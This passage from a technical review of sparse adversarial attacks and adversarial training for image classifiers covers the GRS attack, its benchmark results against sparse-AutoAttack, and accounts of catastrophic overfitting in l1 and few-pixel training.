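When choosing pixels to add, the attack should follow the gradient's ranking only loosely, because the predicted gains can be wrong. On two robust ImageNet models, the gradient predicted that adding any of the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but the margin rose by 0.02 to 0.05. The attack standardises the predicted gains to scores z with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T). A lower temperature T favours high scores more strongly.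 A pixel three standard deviations above average is about twice as likely to be drawn as an average one at T = 4, and 20 times as likely at T = 1.

A high temperature also limits the damage from a bad ranking. If the scores are normally distributed and the helpful changes have only average scores, the paper's bound guarantees that ranked proposals are accepted at least 97% as often as blind ones when T = 4, but only 61% as often when T = 1.

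Removing pixels calls for a lower temperature, T = 1, because the gradient is often a better guide to which current pixels contribute least than to which new pixels to add. On the four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between the gradient's estimate and the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. The correlation for removals also explains which attack wins on CIFAR-10. It was at least 0.36 on the five models where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS, and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won.

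An attack should use the sign of the gradient to choose the colour of each new pixel, setting a colour value to 1 if raising it is predicted to lower the margin and to 0 otherwise. This picked the best of the eight extreme colours in 26 to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models and 15 to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance. Adjusting the colours further did not help.

Finally, the attack should not propose the same pixel twice until it has accepted a change. The gradient stays the same until then, so the attack would otherwise keep returning to a few top-ranked pixels that have already failed.

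### Gradient-guided Random Search

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) puts these rules together. It starts with k random pixels in random colours, then repeats these steps:

1. For each unchanged pixel, predict how much the margin would fall if the pixel took its best extreme colour. If xᵢ꜀ is the original colour value and gᵢ꜀ the gradient, this is Σ_c max(−gᵢ꜀(1 − xᵢ꜀), gᵢ꜀xᵢ꜀).
2. For each changed pixel, estimate how much it currently lowers the margin, −Σ_c gᵢ꜀vᵢ꜀, where vᵢ꜀ is its change.
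3. Draw q pixels to add at T = 4, favouring large predictions, and q pixels to remove at T = 1, favouring small contributions. Skip pixels on the list of recent proposals, and add the new ones to it.
4. Restore the removed pixels and give the added ones the colours indicated by the gradient's sign.
5. Compute the margin and gradient of the new image. If the margin has fallen, accept the image and clear the list. Otherwise, go back to the previous image and its gradient.

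q starts at 80% of k and shrinks to one, as in Sparse-RS. If too few pixels remain off the list, the attack clears the list.

#### Results

The main comparison covered 18 settings: 13 on CIFAR-10, mostly at k = 20, and five ImageNet models at k = 50. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps. On 17 of the 18, GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it, and it matched or beat the best single attack in the ensemble. It was significantly stronger than the ensemble on eight settings and significantly weaker on one.

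GRS also needs less computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image and sparse-AutoAttack uses up to 70,000. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while running all three members of the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble in full took 527 to 699 seconds.

These are the robust accuracies for a selection of the models:

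| Model | k | Better Sparse-PGD run | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞-trained ResNet-18 | 20 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l2-trained ResNet-18 | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
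| ImageNet, l∞-trained ResNet-50 (Salman and colleagues) | 50 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, l∞-trained transformer | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

Older attacks were much weaker than GRS on CIFAR-10. PGD₀ left the nine publicly available robust models with 15 to 30% accuracy and σ-zero left them with 19 to 37%, compared with 3 to 12% for GRS. σ-zero came closer to GRS on ImageNet, matching it on two of the five models and trailing it by 1.5 to 10.8 points on the other three.

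#### The effect of accepting only improvements

The acceptance rule matters far more than any other part of GRS. Making GRS accept every candidate raised robust accuracy by 11.5 to 29.2 points on the five CIFAR-10 settings tested, and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. On one l∞-trained CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy rose from 4.6% to 26.1%.

Other changes had smaller effects. In an earlier version of GRS, using random colours for new pixels weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, and choosing pixels blindly weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3. Allowing repeated proposals made little difference on most models but weakened the attack by 4.0 points on sTRADES.

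This is strong evidence for the rule in a swap-based search, but it does not prove that the same rule accounts for all of Sparse-PGD's failures. Sparse-PGD also accepts every candidate, yet it reduced accuracy to 9.4% on the model where the altered GRS reduced it only to 26.1%. Sparse-PGD's continuous mask carries information from one step to the next, which may partly make up for the missing check.

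On sTRADES, GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, and removing any of several gradient-based parts made GRS weaker. This is also puzzling, because none of the measurements for single changes suggests that the gradient should help there. The paper does not explain the result.

#### Where GRS loses

GRS did worst on the l2-trained ResNet-18, where it left 6.4% accuracy and the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble left 4.7%. The ensemble broke 50 images that GRS missed, and GRS broke 15 that the ensemble missed. An earlier version of GRS with 23,000 steps, which used about as much computation as the full ensemble, still left 5.6%. Gradients are fairly informative on this model, and both versions of Sparse-PGD beat GRS on it.

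Sparse-AutoAttack was also significantly stronger than GRS on the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 100 pixels, reducing accuracy to 0.3% compared with 0.9%. With a budget of 50 pixels, it was significantly stronger in one of three repeated runs.

GRS needs gradients, so it cannot replace Sparse-RS when an attacker can only query the model. Even with full access, an evaluator with enough compute should run both GRS and sparse-AutoAttack. Together they reduced the accuracy of the l2-trained ResNet-18 to 3.9% and that of the ImageNet transformer to 23.4%, in each case lower than either attack achieved alone.

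## Adversarial training against l1 attacks and why it can collapse

Adversarial training against an l1 attack can appear to succeed and still produce a network with almost no robustness. At some point during training, a stronger attack with the same budget begins to succeed on nearly every image, even though the network still classifies the training attack's examples correctly. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

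Wong and colleagues described catastrophic overfitting in 2020 for training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step l∞ attack that moves every coordinate by the whole budget. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a typical example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 8/255. Around the thirteenth epoch (pass through the training images), accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD suddenly dropped, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The network had overfitted to FGSM. Training with a one-step version of DeepFool failed in the same way.

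Adversarial training has its own version of ordinary overfitting, called robust overfitting, in which a model is more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. For instance, an l∞-trained ResNet-18 in *S2O* (2026) had an accuracy of 62.3% on attacked training images and 52.8% on attacked test images. In catastrophic overfitting, the gap is between the model's accuracy under two different attacks on the same images. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) lists smoothing methods as remedies for robust overfitting, and adding noise to the attack as a remedy for catastrophic overfitting.

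Gradient masking is a property of a network, whatever its cause, while catastrophic overfitting is an event during training. The two can overlap, since a collapsed network may have gradients that mislead the training attack. But the masking may be incomplete. In the l1 experiment below, another gradient-based attack fooled the collapsed network on almost every image.

### The collapse under SLIDE

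Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network for 30 epochs against ten-step SLIDE, with an l1 budget of 12 and the usual update share of 1%. During training they measured accuracy under the same SLIDE attack and under 100 steps of l1-APGD. At first the network was robust to both attacks. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under l1-APGD fell close to 0% on both the training and the test set, while it remained very robust to SLIDE.

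Wong and colleagues had seen the collapse with a one-step attack, where the obvious remedy is to take more steps, but SLIDE already took ten. Croce and Hein recount that other groups had run into similar trouble. Maini and colleagues trained a network against an l1 version of PGD, and its robust accuracy was below 8% at ε = 12. Liu and colleagues trained another, and the B&B attack cut its robust accuracy to less than half the figure measured with l1 PGD.

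Croce and Hein prevented the collapse by raising the share of coordinates that SLIDE changes at each step from 1% to 5%, or from 31 to 154 coordinates. The resulting network had a robust accuracy of only about 50%. They attributed this to the weaker training attack, since larger shares made SLIDE less effective on most of the classifiers they tested.

That explanation is doubtful for l1-trained networks. On their own l1-trained model, 100 steps of SLIDE reduced accuracy to 66.6% with a share of 1%, 64.4% with 3% and 65.7% with 10%, so the attack was slightly stronger with the larger shares. The two models of Maini and colleagues, which had also trained on l1 examples, were most vulnerable at 3% too. A network in the middle of l1 training is probably more like these models than like the l2- and l∞-trained ones on which 1% worked best.

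### Training with l1-APGD

Replacing SLIDE with ten steps of l1-APGD avoided the collapse without the low final robustness. Croce and Hein used the single-budget version and lowered the initial share of coordinates updated per step from 20% to 5%. The attack readjusts this share after every 4% of its steps, which in a ten-step run means after every step. If the attack starts from the unmodified image, its first step changes 154 coordinates by about 0.08 each. If the best image then differs from the original in all 154, the next step changes about 102. The training examples therefore combine steps that change many coordinates with steps that change few, in proportions that vary from image to image.

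The network was a PreAct ResNet-18, a mid-sized design, with a smooth activation function (softplus). It trained for 100 epochs on randomly cropped and flipped images, with a learning rate that rose to 0.1 and then fell. This is the model from the earlier attack comparisons, with 87.1% clean accuracy and 60.3% robust accuracy under l1-AutoAttack at ε = 12. Attacks from outside the AutoAttack ensemble barely lowered its robust accuracy, so the network had learned to resist more than l1-APGD.

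Before this, the most l1-robust models came from training on several norms at once. The three in Croce and Hein's comparison had robust accuracies of 46.5 to 51.9% and clean accuracies of 82.0 to 84.6%. Training on l1 alone gave higher robust and clean accuracy, although training a model to withstand l2 and l∞ attacks as well is harder.

Training on a different norm protects much less against l1 attacks. Engstrom and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks, one on l2 attacks and one on l∞ attacks. Under l1-AutoAttack, the l2-trained network kept 26.9% accuracy and the l∞-trained network kept 4.9%. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets the training attack change a single coordinate by up to 0.5, which somewhat resembles a sparse attack, whereas an l∞ training attack can make only tiny changes to each coordinate.

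### Testing the sparsity explanation

Croce and Hein say that they have no final explanation for the collapse, but they offer a hypothesis. It can be laid out as four claims:

1. SLIDE produces training perturbations of roughly one sparsity level.
2. The network learns to resist perturbations of that kind.
3. This leaves it open to other perturbations within the same l1 budget.
4. An attack that varies its sparsity therefore prevents the collapse.

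Starting from the unmodified image, SLIDE can change at most 310 coordinates in ten steps of 31, about a tenth of the image, and fewer if the same coordinates keep the largest gradient entries. The l1 budget allows perturbations of all 3,072. SLIDE's two-stage projection further limits the perturbations it can reach, since it tends to leave such sparse steps well inside the l1 ball. Croce and Hein do not report how many coordinates the training perturbations changed, or how much that number varied between images.

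The network learned to resist the training attack on test images too, so it had not just memorised the examples. It may have become robust to sparse perturbations, or its gradients may have led SLIDE to the wrong coordinates while sparse adversarial examples still existed. The published curves cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they compare ten steps of SLIDE with 100 steps of l1-APGD, which differs in both method and search length. Running SLIDE for 100 steps on the collapsed network, with the share still at 1%, would have helped. If that also broke the network, sparsity would be a poor explanation.

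The near-zero accuracy under l1-APGD proves that adversarial examples still existed within the budget. It does not establish that they were denser than SLIDE's, because l1-APGD changes hundreds of coordinates per step early in its search but only a few dozen by the end.

A different sort of training provides better evidence that a network can learn to withstand large changes to a few pixels and still fail against smaller changes to many. Scionis and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 models that Zhong and Liu had trained only against attacks on a limited number of pixels. At an l1 budget of 12, the models kept 0.0% and 0.2% accuracy under l1-AutoAttack. These results make the third claim plausible, but they cannot establish what happened in the SLIDE run, because neither model was trained against l1 attacks.

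The success of l1-APGD fits the fourth claim, but l1-APGD differs from SLIDE not only in its sparsity but also in using the exact projection and an adaptive step size. Tramèr and Boneh had noticed earlier that a fixed share leads to overfitting. They used random shares instead, but they also increased the number of steps from ten to 20.

SLIDE with a share of 5% is the cleanest comparison, because apparently only the share changed. It also counts against the hypothesis, because training did not collapse even though every step still moved the same number of coordinates. Varying that number therefore seems unnecessary. Dense perturbations may be enough, since ten steps of 154 coordinates each can reach half the image.

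### Fast-EG-l1: steps along the full gradient

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against $l_1$ Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that catastrophic overfitting is more likely under l1 budgets than under l2 or l∞ ones. They traced it to the coordinate-wise steps of existing l1 attacks, which are strongly biased towards sparse perturbations. A network can overfit to these sparse perturbations and become vulnerable to relatively dense ones.

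Their remedy, Fast-EG-l1, is a one-step attack for training ("EG" stands for Euclidean geometry). Its update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2}\Big),$$

where Π projects onto the l1 ball whose radius is the training budget. The attack does not select any coordinates. It moves each one in proportion to its gradient entry, as an l2 attack would, and only the projection refers to the l1 norm. Jiang and colleagues set the step length α to √ε and the training budget to 2ε, where ε is the budget that the finished network should withstand.

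The step length has a natural interpretation. No coordinate can change by more than 1, so a perturbation with an l1 size of at most ε satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i \delta_i^2 \;\le\; \max_j|\delta_j| \sum_i|\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Its Euclidean length is therefore at most √ε, or about 3.46 for ε = 12. A perturbation reaches this length if it changes twelve coordinates by 1 each. Fast-EG-l1 takes a step of this length, the maximum the evaluation budget allows, but spreads it across the coordinates in proportion to the gradient.

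Suppose ε = 1, the gradient is (4, 2, 2, 1), which has a Euclidean length of 5, and every coordinate has enough room in the box. The step is then (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Its changes add up to 1.8, which is within the training budget of 2, so the projection leaves all four unchanged. With a training budget of 1, the projection would subtract 0.2 from each and leave (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0). An attack that moves one coordinate per step would put the entire change on the first. The larger training budget therefore makes the perturbation both larger and denser.

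#### Accuracy and cost

Jiang and colleagues compared Fast-EG-l1 with training on l1-APGD and with several one-step methods developed for other norms. FGSM-RS starts from a random point, N-FGSM starts from stronger noise, and NuAT adds a penalty to the training loss. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with training time in brackets.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 |
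|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 55.8% (2.58 h) | 42.2% (2.58 h) | – |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.3% (0.67 h) | 38.0% (0.67 h) | 46.7% (22.1 h) |
| NuAT | 48.4% (1.01 h) | 36.5% (1.05 h) | 45.8% (29.2 h) |
| N-FGSM | 44.2% (0.65 h) | 35.8% (0.66 h) | 30.3% (23.5 h) |
| FGSM-RS | 36.3% (0.76 h) | 33.2% (0.71 h) | 36.6% (22.1 h) |

Fast-EG-l1 had the highest robust accuracy of the one-step methods on all three datasets, though it beat NuAT by only 1 to 2 points. It needs no extra memory. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it took about a quarter as long as l1-APGD, but its robust accuracy was 5.5 and 4.2 points lower, respectively.

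Jiang and colleagues' l1-trained CIFAR-10 model has stayed robust in later testing. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues measured its accuracy at 52.0% under l1-AutoAttack and 51.7% under their largest ensemble of attacks. A network that had overfitted to its own training attack would probably have lost more accuracy. The robustness came with lower clean accuracy, which was 76.1% with Fast-EG-l1, 11 points below that of Croce and Hein's model.

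The results are less informative about the diagnosis. When the training budget was ε instead of 2ε, Fast-EG-l1 reached a robust accuracy of only 38.2% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 36.3% of FGSM-RS. If the FGSM-RS run also used a training budget of ε, changing the direction of the step added about 2 points, and doubling the budget added the other 12. No method in the comparison ended with robust accuracy near zero, so the final accuracies show which method is more robust but don't reproduce the abrupt failure that Croce and Hein saw.

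#### Where the two diagnoses part

Croce and Hein agree with Jiang and colleagues that the training attack explores too little of the l1 set, but they identify different problems with its perturbations. Croce and Hein argue that the perturbations all have a similar sparsity and propose an attack that adapts, whereas Jiang and colleagues argue that they are too sparse and propose to stop moving selected coordinates.

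The run with a 5% share supports density over variety as the explanation. But l1-APGD also moves selected coordinates, and training with it neither collapsed nor fell behind, so coordinate-wise steps alone are not enough to cause collapse, though very narrow ones may be dangerous. Both results fit the claim that the training attack has to reach dense perturbations to avoid collapse, whatever kind of step it uses. An experiment could test this by varying the density of the training perturbations while keeping the number of steps, the projection and the training budget fixed. Neither group has published such a comparison.

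### Other accounts of the collapse

Research on l∞ training has produced several more explanations, mostly for one-step attacks.

One explanation for the collapse, argued in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), is local non-linearity. If the loss curves sharply near an image, one large step along the gradient can miss the region where the loss is highest, and the network then trains on weak adversarial examples. This could also happen with SLIDE, even though it takes ten steps, because each step is large. In Croce and Hein's tests, each step moved the chosen coordinates by about 0.1, three times the total change that the usual l∞ budget allows.

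*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) instead examines the role of the training images. It divided the CIFAR-10 training set into subsets by the size of each image's gradient, then trained on each subset separately with FGSM-RS. As the step size increased, training collapsed first on the subsets with large gradients. Because the experiment changed the training images rather than only observing a correlation during training, it is fairly strong evidence that some images are more likely to trigger a collapse. It does not explain why a network that has begun to fail stays robust to the training attack.

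#### Concentrated gradients and the participation ratio

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, relate the collapse to the shape of the gradient. They measure how many coordinates contribute meaningfully to a gradient g with a version of the participation ratio, a quantity from physics:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \Big(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\Big)^2.$$

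This is the same formula as the effective support that Shirian and colleagues used for perturbations.

An l∞ step moves all d coordinates equally, even those whose gradient entries are tiny. The angle θ between this step and the gradient satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}.$$

If the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the angle between the step and the gradient is zero. If the gradient is concentrated evenly on 31 coordinates, the cosine is 0.10 and the angle is about 84°, so the step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari hypothesize that collapse occurs when concentrated gradients are combined with an l∞ budget.

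In one-step training on CIFAR-10, training with an l∞ budget of 8/255 collapsed, and the size of the gradient rose during the collapse. Training with an l2 budget of 32/255 remained stable. For lp norms between these two, values of p of 32 or more delayed the collapse without removing the risk, while lower values prevented it but gave less robustness to l∞ attacks. The proposed method therefore adjusts p during training, using a lower value when the gradient is more concentrated.

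The l2 and l∞ perturbations differ in size as well as in norm, which complicates the comparison. A change of 8/255 to every coordinate has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 14 times the l2 budget of 32/255. The l2 training may have been stable partly because its perturbations were small. Mehouachi and Jabari recognise that larger p permits longer perturbations, and treat this as part of the mechanism.

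Their analysis covers only p of 2 or more. If the pattern continued down to p = 1, l1 would be the safest norm, which is the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found. However, the step and the gradient can also be misaligned under l1. SLIDE moves 31 coordinates equally, and if the gradient is spread evenly over the image, the angle between the step and the gradient is again 84°. Steps along the gradient itself, as in l2 attacks and Fast-EG-l1, have an angle of zero. So both kinds of collapse might come from a mismatch between the shapes of the step and the gradient, with l∞ steps too dense and SLIDE's too sparse.

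This explanation is speculative. Training with a share of 5% did not collapse, even though the angle for the same evenly spread gradient is still 77°. For the explanation to hold, either the mismatch must matter only beyond some threshold, or real gradients must be concentrated enough for 154 coordinates to capture most of them. Measuring the participation ratio during l1 training would help to settle this.

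Adversarial training against few-pixel attacks can also collapse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against $l_0$ Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) attributes this to one-step attacks that perturb the wrong pixels.

In all these accounts, the network adapts to a defect in the training attack, but they differ on where the defect lies and may not all describe the same event. The remedies are also incomplete. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* notes that even N-FGSM collapses at larger l∞ budgets. Mehouachi and Jabari wrote in 2025 that the fundamental mechanism "remains elusive", which is still a fair description for l1 training with a multi-step attack.

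### Training on several norms at once

An attacker isn't limited to one norm, so a defender may want a single network that withstands l1, l2 and l∞ attacks. The simplest approach, AVG, runs a separate attack for each norm on every training image and minimises the average of the three losses. Tramèr and Boneh described this strategy and another that trains only on whichever of the three adversarial examples has the highest loss.

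Maini and colleagues' multi steepest descent (MSD) combines the norms in a single attack. At each step it computes three candidates, one for each norm, projects each onto that norm's ball, and continues from the candidate with the highest loss. The attack can therefore follow an l∞ step that changes the whole image with an l1 step that changes only a few coordinates.

These methods gave the best l1 robustness at a time when training on l1 alone failed. The density explanation may account for this, since l2 and l∞ examples change nearly every coordinate and would expose the network to the dense perturbations that the l1 attack missed. But the experiments were not designed to test this, and the extra examples might have helped in some other way.

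#### Fine-tuning on the two extreme norms

Running three attacks per image takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* introduced extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), which uses only l1 and l∞ attacks and trains each batch on one of them. E-AT needs as little as a third of the computation of earlier multi-norm methods. When it starts from a network already robust in one norm, it needs only three more epochs on CIFAR-10 or one on ImageNet.

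The reason for leaving out l2 is geometric, and a linear loss with gradient w shows how it works. Ignoring the box, an l1 attacker with budget ε₁ can raise the loss by A = ε₁ max|wᵢ|, and an l∞ attacker with budget ε∞ can raise it by B = ε∞ Σ|wᵢ|. An l2 attacker with budget r can raise it by r‖w‖₂. The squared length of w is at most max|wᵢ| times Σ|wᵢ|, so

$$r\|w\|_2 \;\le\; r\sqrt{\frac{AB}{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}} \;\le\; \frac{r}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}}\,\max(A,B).$$

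Against a linear classifier, an l2 attack with budget r can do no better than the stronger of the l1 and l∞ attacks if r is at most √(ε₁ε∞). With an l1 budget of 12 and an l∞ budget of 8/255, this limit is 0.61, slightly above the usual l2 budget of 0.5. A linear classifier that withstands both attacks therefore also withstands l2 attacks at the usual budget. Neural networks are not linear, so for them this result is only a reason to expect some l2 protection.

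A later method, RAMP, by Jiang and Singh (not the Jiang behind Fast-EG-l1), adds a term to the loss that makes a network's logits similar under attacks in different norms. *S2O* extends RAMP with a penalty that reduces correlations between the network's weights. In separate l∞ tests, this penalty made each training epoch about a fifth longer.

*S2O* compares these methods using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two sets of budgets, both with an l1 budget of 12. The narrow set has an l2 budget of 0.5 and an l∞ budget of 2/255, and the wide set has 1.5 and 8/255. "All three" is the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack.

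| Method | Clean, narrow | l1, narrow | All three, narrow | Clean, wide | l1, wide | All three, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 87.2 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 83.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 85.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 74.6 | 50.3 | 35.6 |
| RAMP | 86.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 74.4 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| RAMP with the S²O penalty | 87.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 74.9 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

With the narrow budgets, every image that a model classified correctly under the l1 attack was also classified correctly under the other two, so robustness to all three attacks equaled l1 robustness for every method. With the wide budgets, the l2 attack became the hardest. E-AT's accuracy under l2 attacks fell to 25.5%, compared with 36 to 38% for the other methods. This is unsurprising, since an l2 budget of 1.5 is far outside the range that the linear argument covers.

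Broader protection reduces l1 robustness, but not by much. Moving from the narrow to the wide budgets lowered l1 accuracy by 2.5 to 8 points. Clean accuracy fell more than l1 accuracy for every method. It dropped 3.7 points for E-AT and 11 to 12 points for the others.

### The highest l1 accuracies so far

The 59.9% in *S2O* is the highest l1 figure from 2025 or 2026 among these works, but it does not exceed the 60.3% that Croce and Hein reported in 2021. Their figure comes from 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 0.4-point difference is within sampling error. The newer network also withstands small l2 and l∞ perturbations and has the same clean accuracy of 87.1%, which is some progress, but l1 robustness at ε = 12 has hardly changed in five years.

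Comparisons across papers are risky here, because the training recipe matters so much. Croce and Hein's method reached 60.3% in their own hands and 55.8% when Jiang and colleagues ran it. Scionis and colleagues tested models under the same conditions, but did not include Croce and Hein's model or any of the RAMP models. These are the highest l1 results in their pool of 20 CIFAR-10 models, at ε = 12:

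| Model | Norms in training | l1-AutoAttack | Largest new ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | l1 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Rade and colleagues | l2 | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| Maini and colleagues | l1, l2, l∞ | 41.3 | 40.3 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | l2 | 34.4 | 34.5 |

The l2-trained model of Rade and colleagues did slightly better than a model trained directly on l1 attacks. Improvements in l2 training have evidently also raised l1 robustness, far above the 26.9% of Engstrom and colleagues' older l2 model. By contrast, no l∞-trained model in the pool kept more than 16.5% accuracy under l1 attack, though several came from the top of the l∞ rankings.

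Recent multi-norm work does not always test robustness to l1 attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with AVG, MSD, E-AT and RAMP, all of which can train on l1 attacks, but its score for robustness across norms averages only the l2 and l∞ accuracies.

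## Adversarial training against few-pixel attacks

Few-pixel attacks can also generate the examples for adversarial training. Since the attack runs on every batch, it has to find damaging pixels within a few steps. This rules out Sparse-RS, which needs thousands of queries per image. *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2024), the conference version of the Sparse-PGD work, reports that training with 20 steps of Sparse-RS gave only trivial robustness.

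### Training on PGD₀

Croce and Hein trained networks on PGD₀ examples in 2019. Zhong and colleagues repeated this training on CIFAR-10 with the original settings and a budget of 20 pixels. Their network had 77.5% accuracy on clean images and 56.0% under PGD₀, but only 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack. A second network, trained with the TRADES loss described below, had 61.1% accuracy under PGD₀ and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack. Both were less robust to sparse-AutoAttack than l∞-trained models, which had 5.3 to 6.7% accuracy without training on any few-pixel attack.

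This resembles the collapse under SLIDE, since the networks resist the training attack but almost no stronger attack. No training curves have been published for these runs, so it is unclear whether the robustness disappeared suddenly or never developed. In either case, a likely cause is that PGD₀ often gets stuck on a poor choice of pixels, so the network trains on examples that are far from the worst case.

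### sAT and sTRADES

Zhong and colleagues replaced PGD₀ with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD and used it with two losses. Let f(x) be the class probabilities that the network gives for image x, CE the cross-entropy, and δ the perturbation that Sparse-PGD finds by raising the cross-entropy. The first method, sAT, is ordinary adversarial training:

$$L_{\text{sAT}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

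The second, sTRADES, uses the loss from TRADES, a general training method published in 2019:

$$L_{\text{sTRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ), which is zero when the probability distributions p and q are equal and grows as they differ more. The first term of the loss trains the network to label the clean image correctly, and the second trains it to make the same prediction after the attack. The factor β, which is 6 in the group's later experiments, sets the balance between the two terms.

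Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 on the clean image and 0.4 on the attacked image. The sAT loss is −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92. The sTRADES loss is 0.36 for the clean image plus 6 × 0.18 for the divergence, or about 1.46. If training then raises the probability on the attacked image to 0.7, the divergence falls to zero. The sAT loss is still 0.36, and minimizing it further moves that probability towards 1. In sTRADES, only the clean-image term still favors higher confidence. In effect, sTRADES uses the network's clean prediction as a soft label, which spreads its weight over several classes.

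On CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels, sTRADES reached 61.7% robust accuracy, compared with 36.2% for sAT, and sTRADES also had higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 10 pixels, robust accuracy was 50.2% for sTRADES and 41.6% for sAT. Zhong and colleagues also describe sAT as relatively unstable to train.

#### Changes to the attack during training

Sparse-PGD was adapted for training in several ways, including a larger pixel budget than in testing. Another important change is to pick the projected or unprojected version of the attack at random for each batch. With sTRADES, this gave a robust accuracy of 61.7%, compared with 41.5% using only the projected version and 39.4% using only the unprojected one. Switching between the two every five epochs gave 51.5%.

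The network sees both versions when they alternate every five epochs, so seeing both is not enough. It may have time to adapt to one version before the next switch. This fits Croce and Hein's idea that training fails when the attack is too predictable, though no one has tested that explanation here.

The second change makes the attack wait for ten unchanged steps, instead of three, before it redraws its pixel scores. The attack has only 20 steps, so frequent restarts waste much of the search. This change increased robust accuracy from 51.7% to 61.7%.

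### Why one attack step is not enough

Twenty attack steps per batch make training slow. On one GPU, sAT took 5 hours 16 minutes on CIFAR-10 and sTRADES took 5 hours 30 minutes. On ImageNet-100, sAT took 325 hours, or almost two weeks. Reducing the attack to one step saves most of this time, but lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

In a second paper, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) classify this failure as catastrophic overfitting but note that it lacks the sudden switch seen under other budgets. Clean accuracy instead fluctuates wildly throughout training, and accuracy is higher on the attacked training images than on the clean ones.

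One explanation for the l∞ collapse is that the single step is too long. The network learns to resist the full perturbation, but a smaller change in the same direction still fools it. Zhong and colleagues tested this by applying only a fraction of each one-step, 20-pixel perturbation to sAT networks trained with one attack step. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

| Training budget | Clean | 20% applied | 40% applied | 60% applied | 100% applied | Sparse-AutoAttack |
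|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 77.5 | 69.1 | 80.4 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| 120 pixels | 32.5 | 24.5 | 41.5 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 0.0 |

Weaker versions of the perturbation lower accuracy by about 8 points at most, while sparse-AutoAttack makes the network misclassify every image. The full perturbation raises accuracy, by 13 points in the first row. The attack computes its gradient from the correct label, so the network may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation, but the paper does not examine this.

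Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack perturbs the wrong pixels, and that adjusting the colours cannot repair this. They also found almost no overlap between the pixels chosen by one-step Sparse-PGD and those chosen by sparse-AutoAttack. This is weaker evidence than the table, because many different sets of pixels can fool a network, so two good attacks might also choose different pixels. The comparison also used networks trained with 20 attack steps, which had not collapsed in the same way.

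The conclusion fits the failure of several remedies developed for one-step l∞ training. Robust accuracy was 0.0% with both GradAlign, which aligns the gradients at clean and perturbed images, and ATTA, which reuses perturbations from earlier epochs.

### A rougher loss surface

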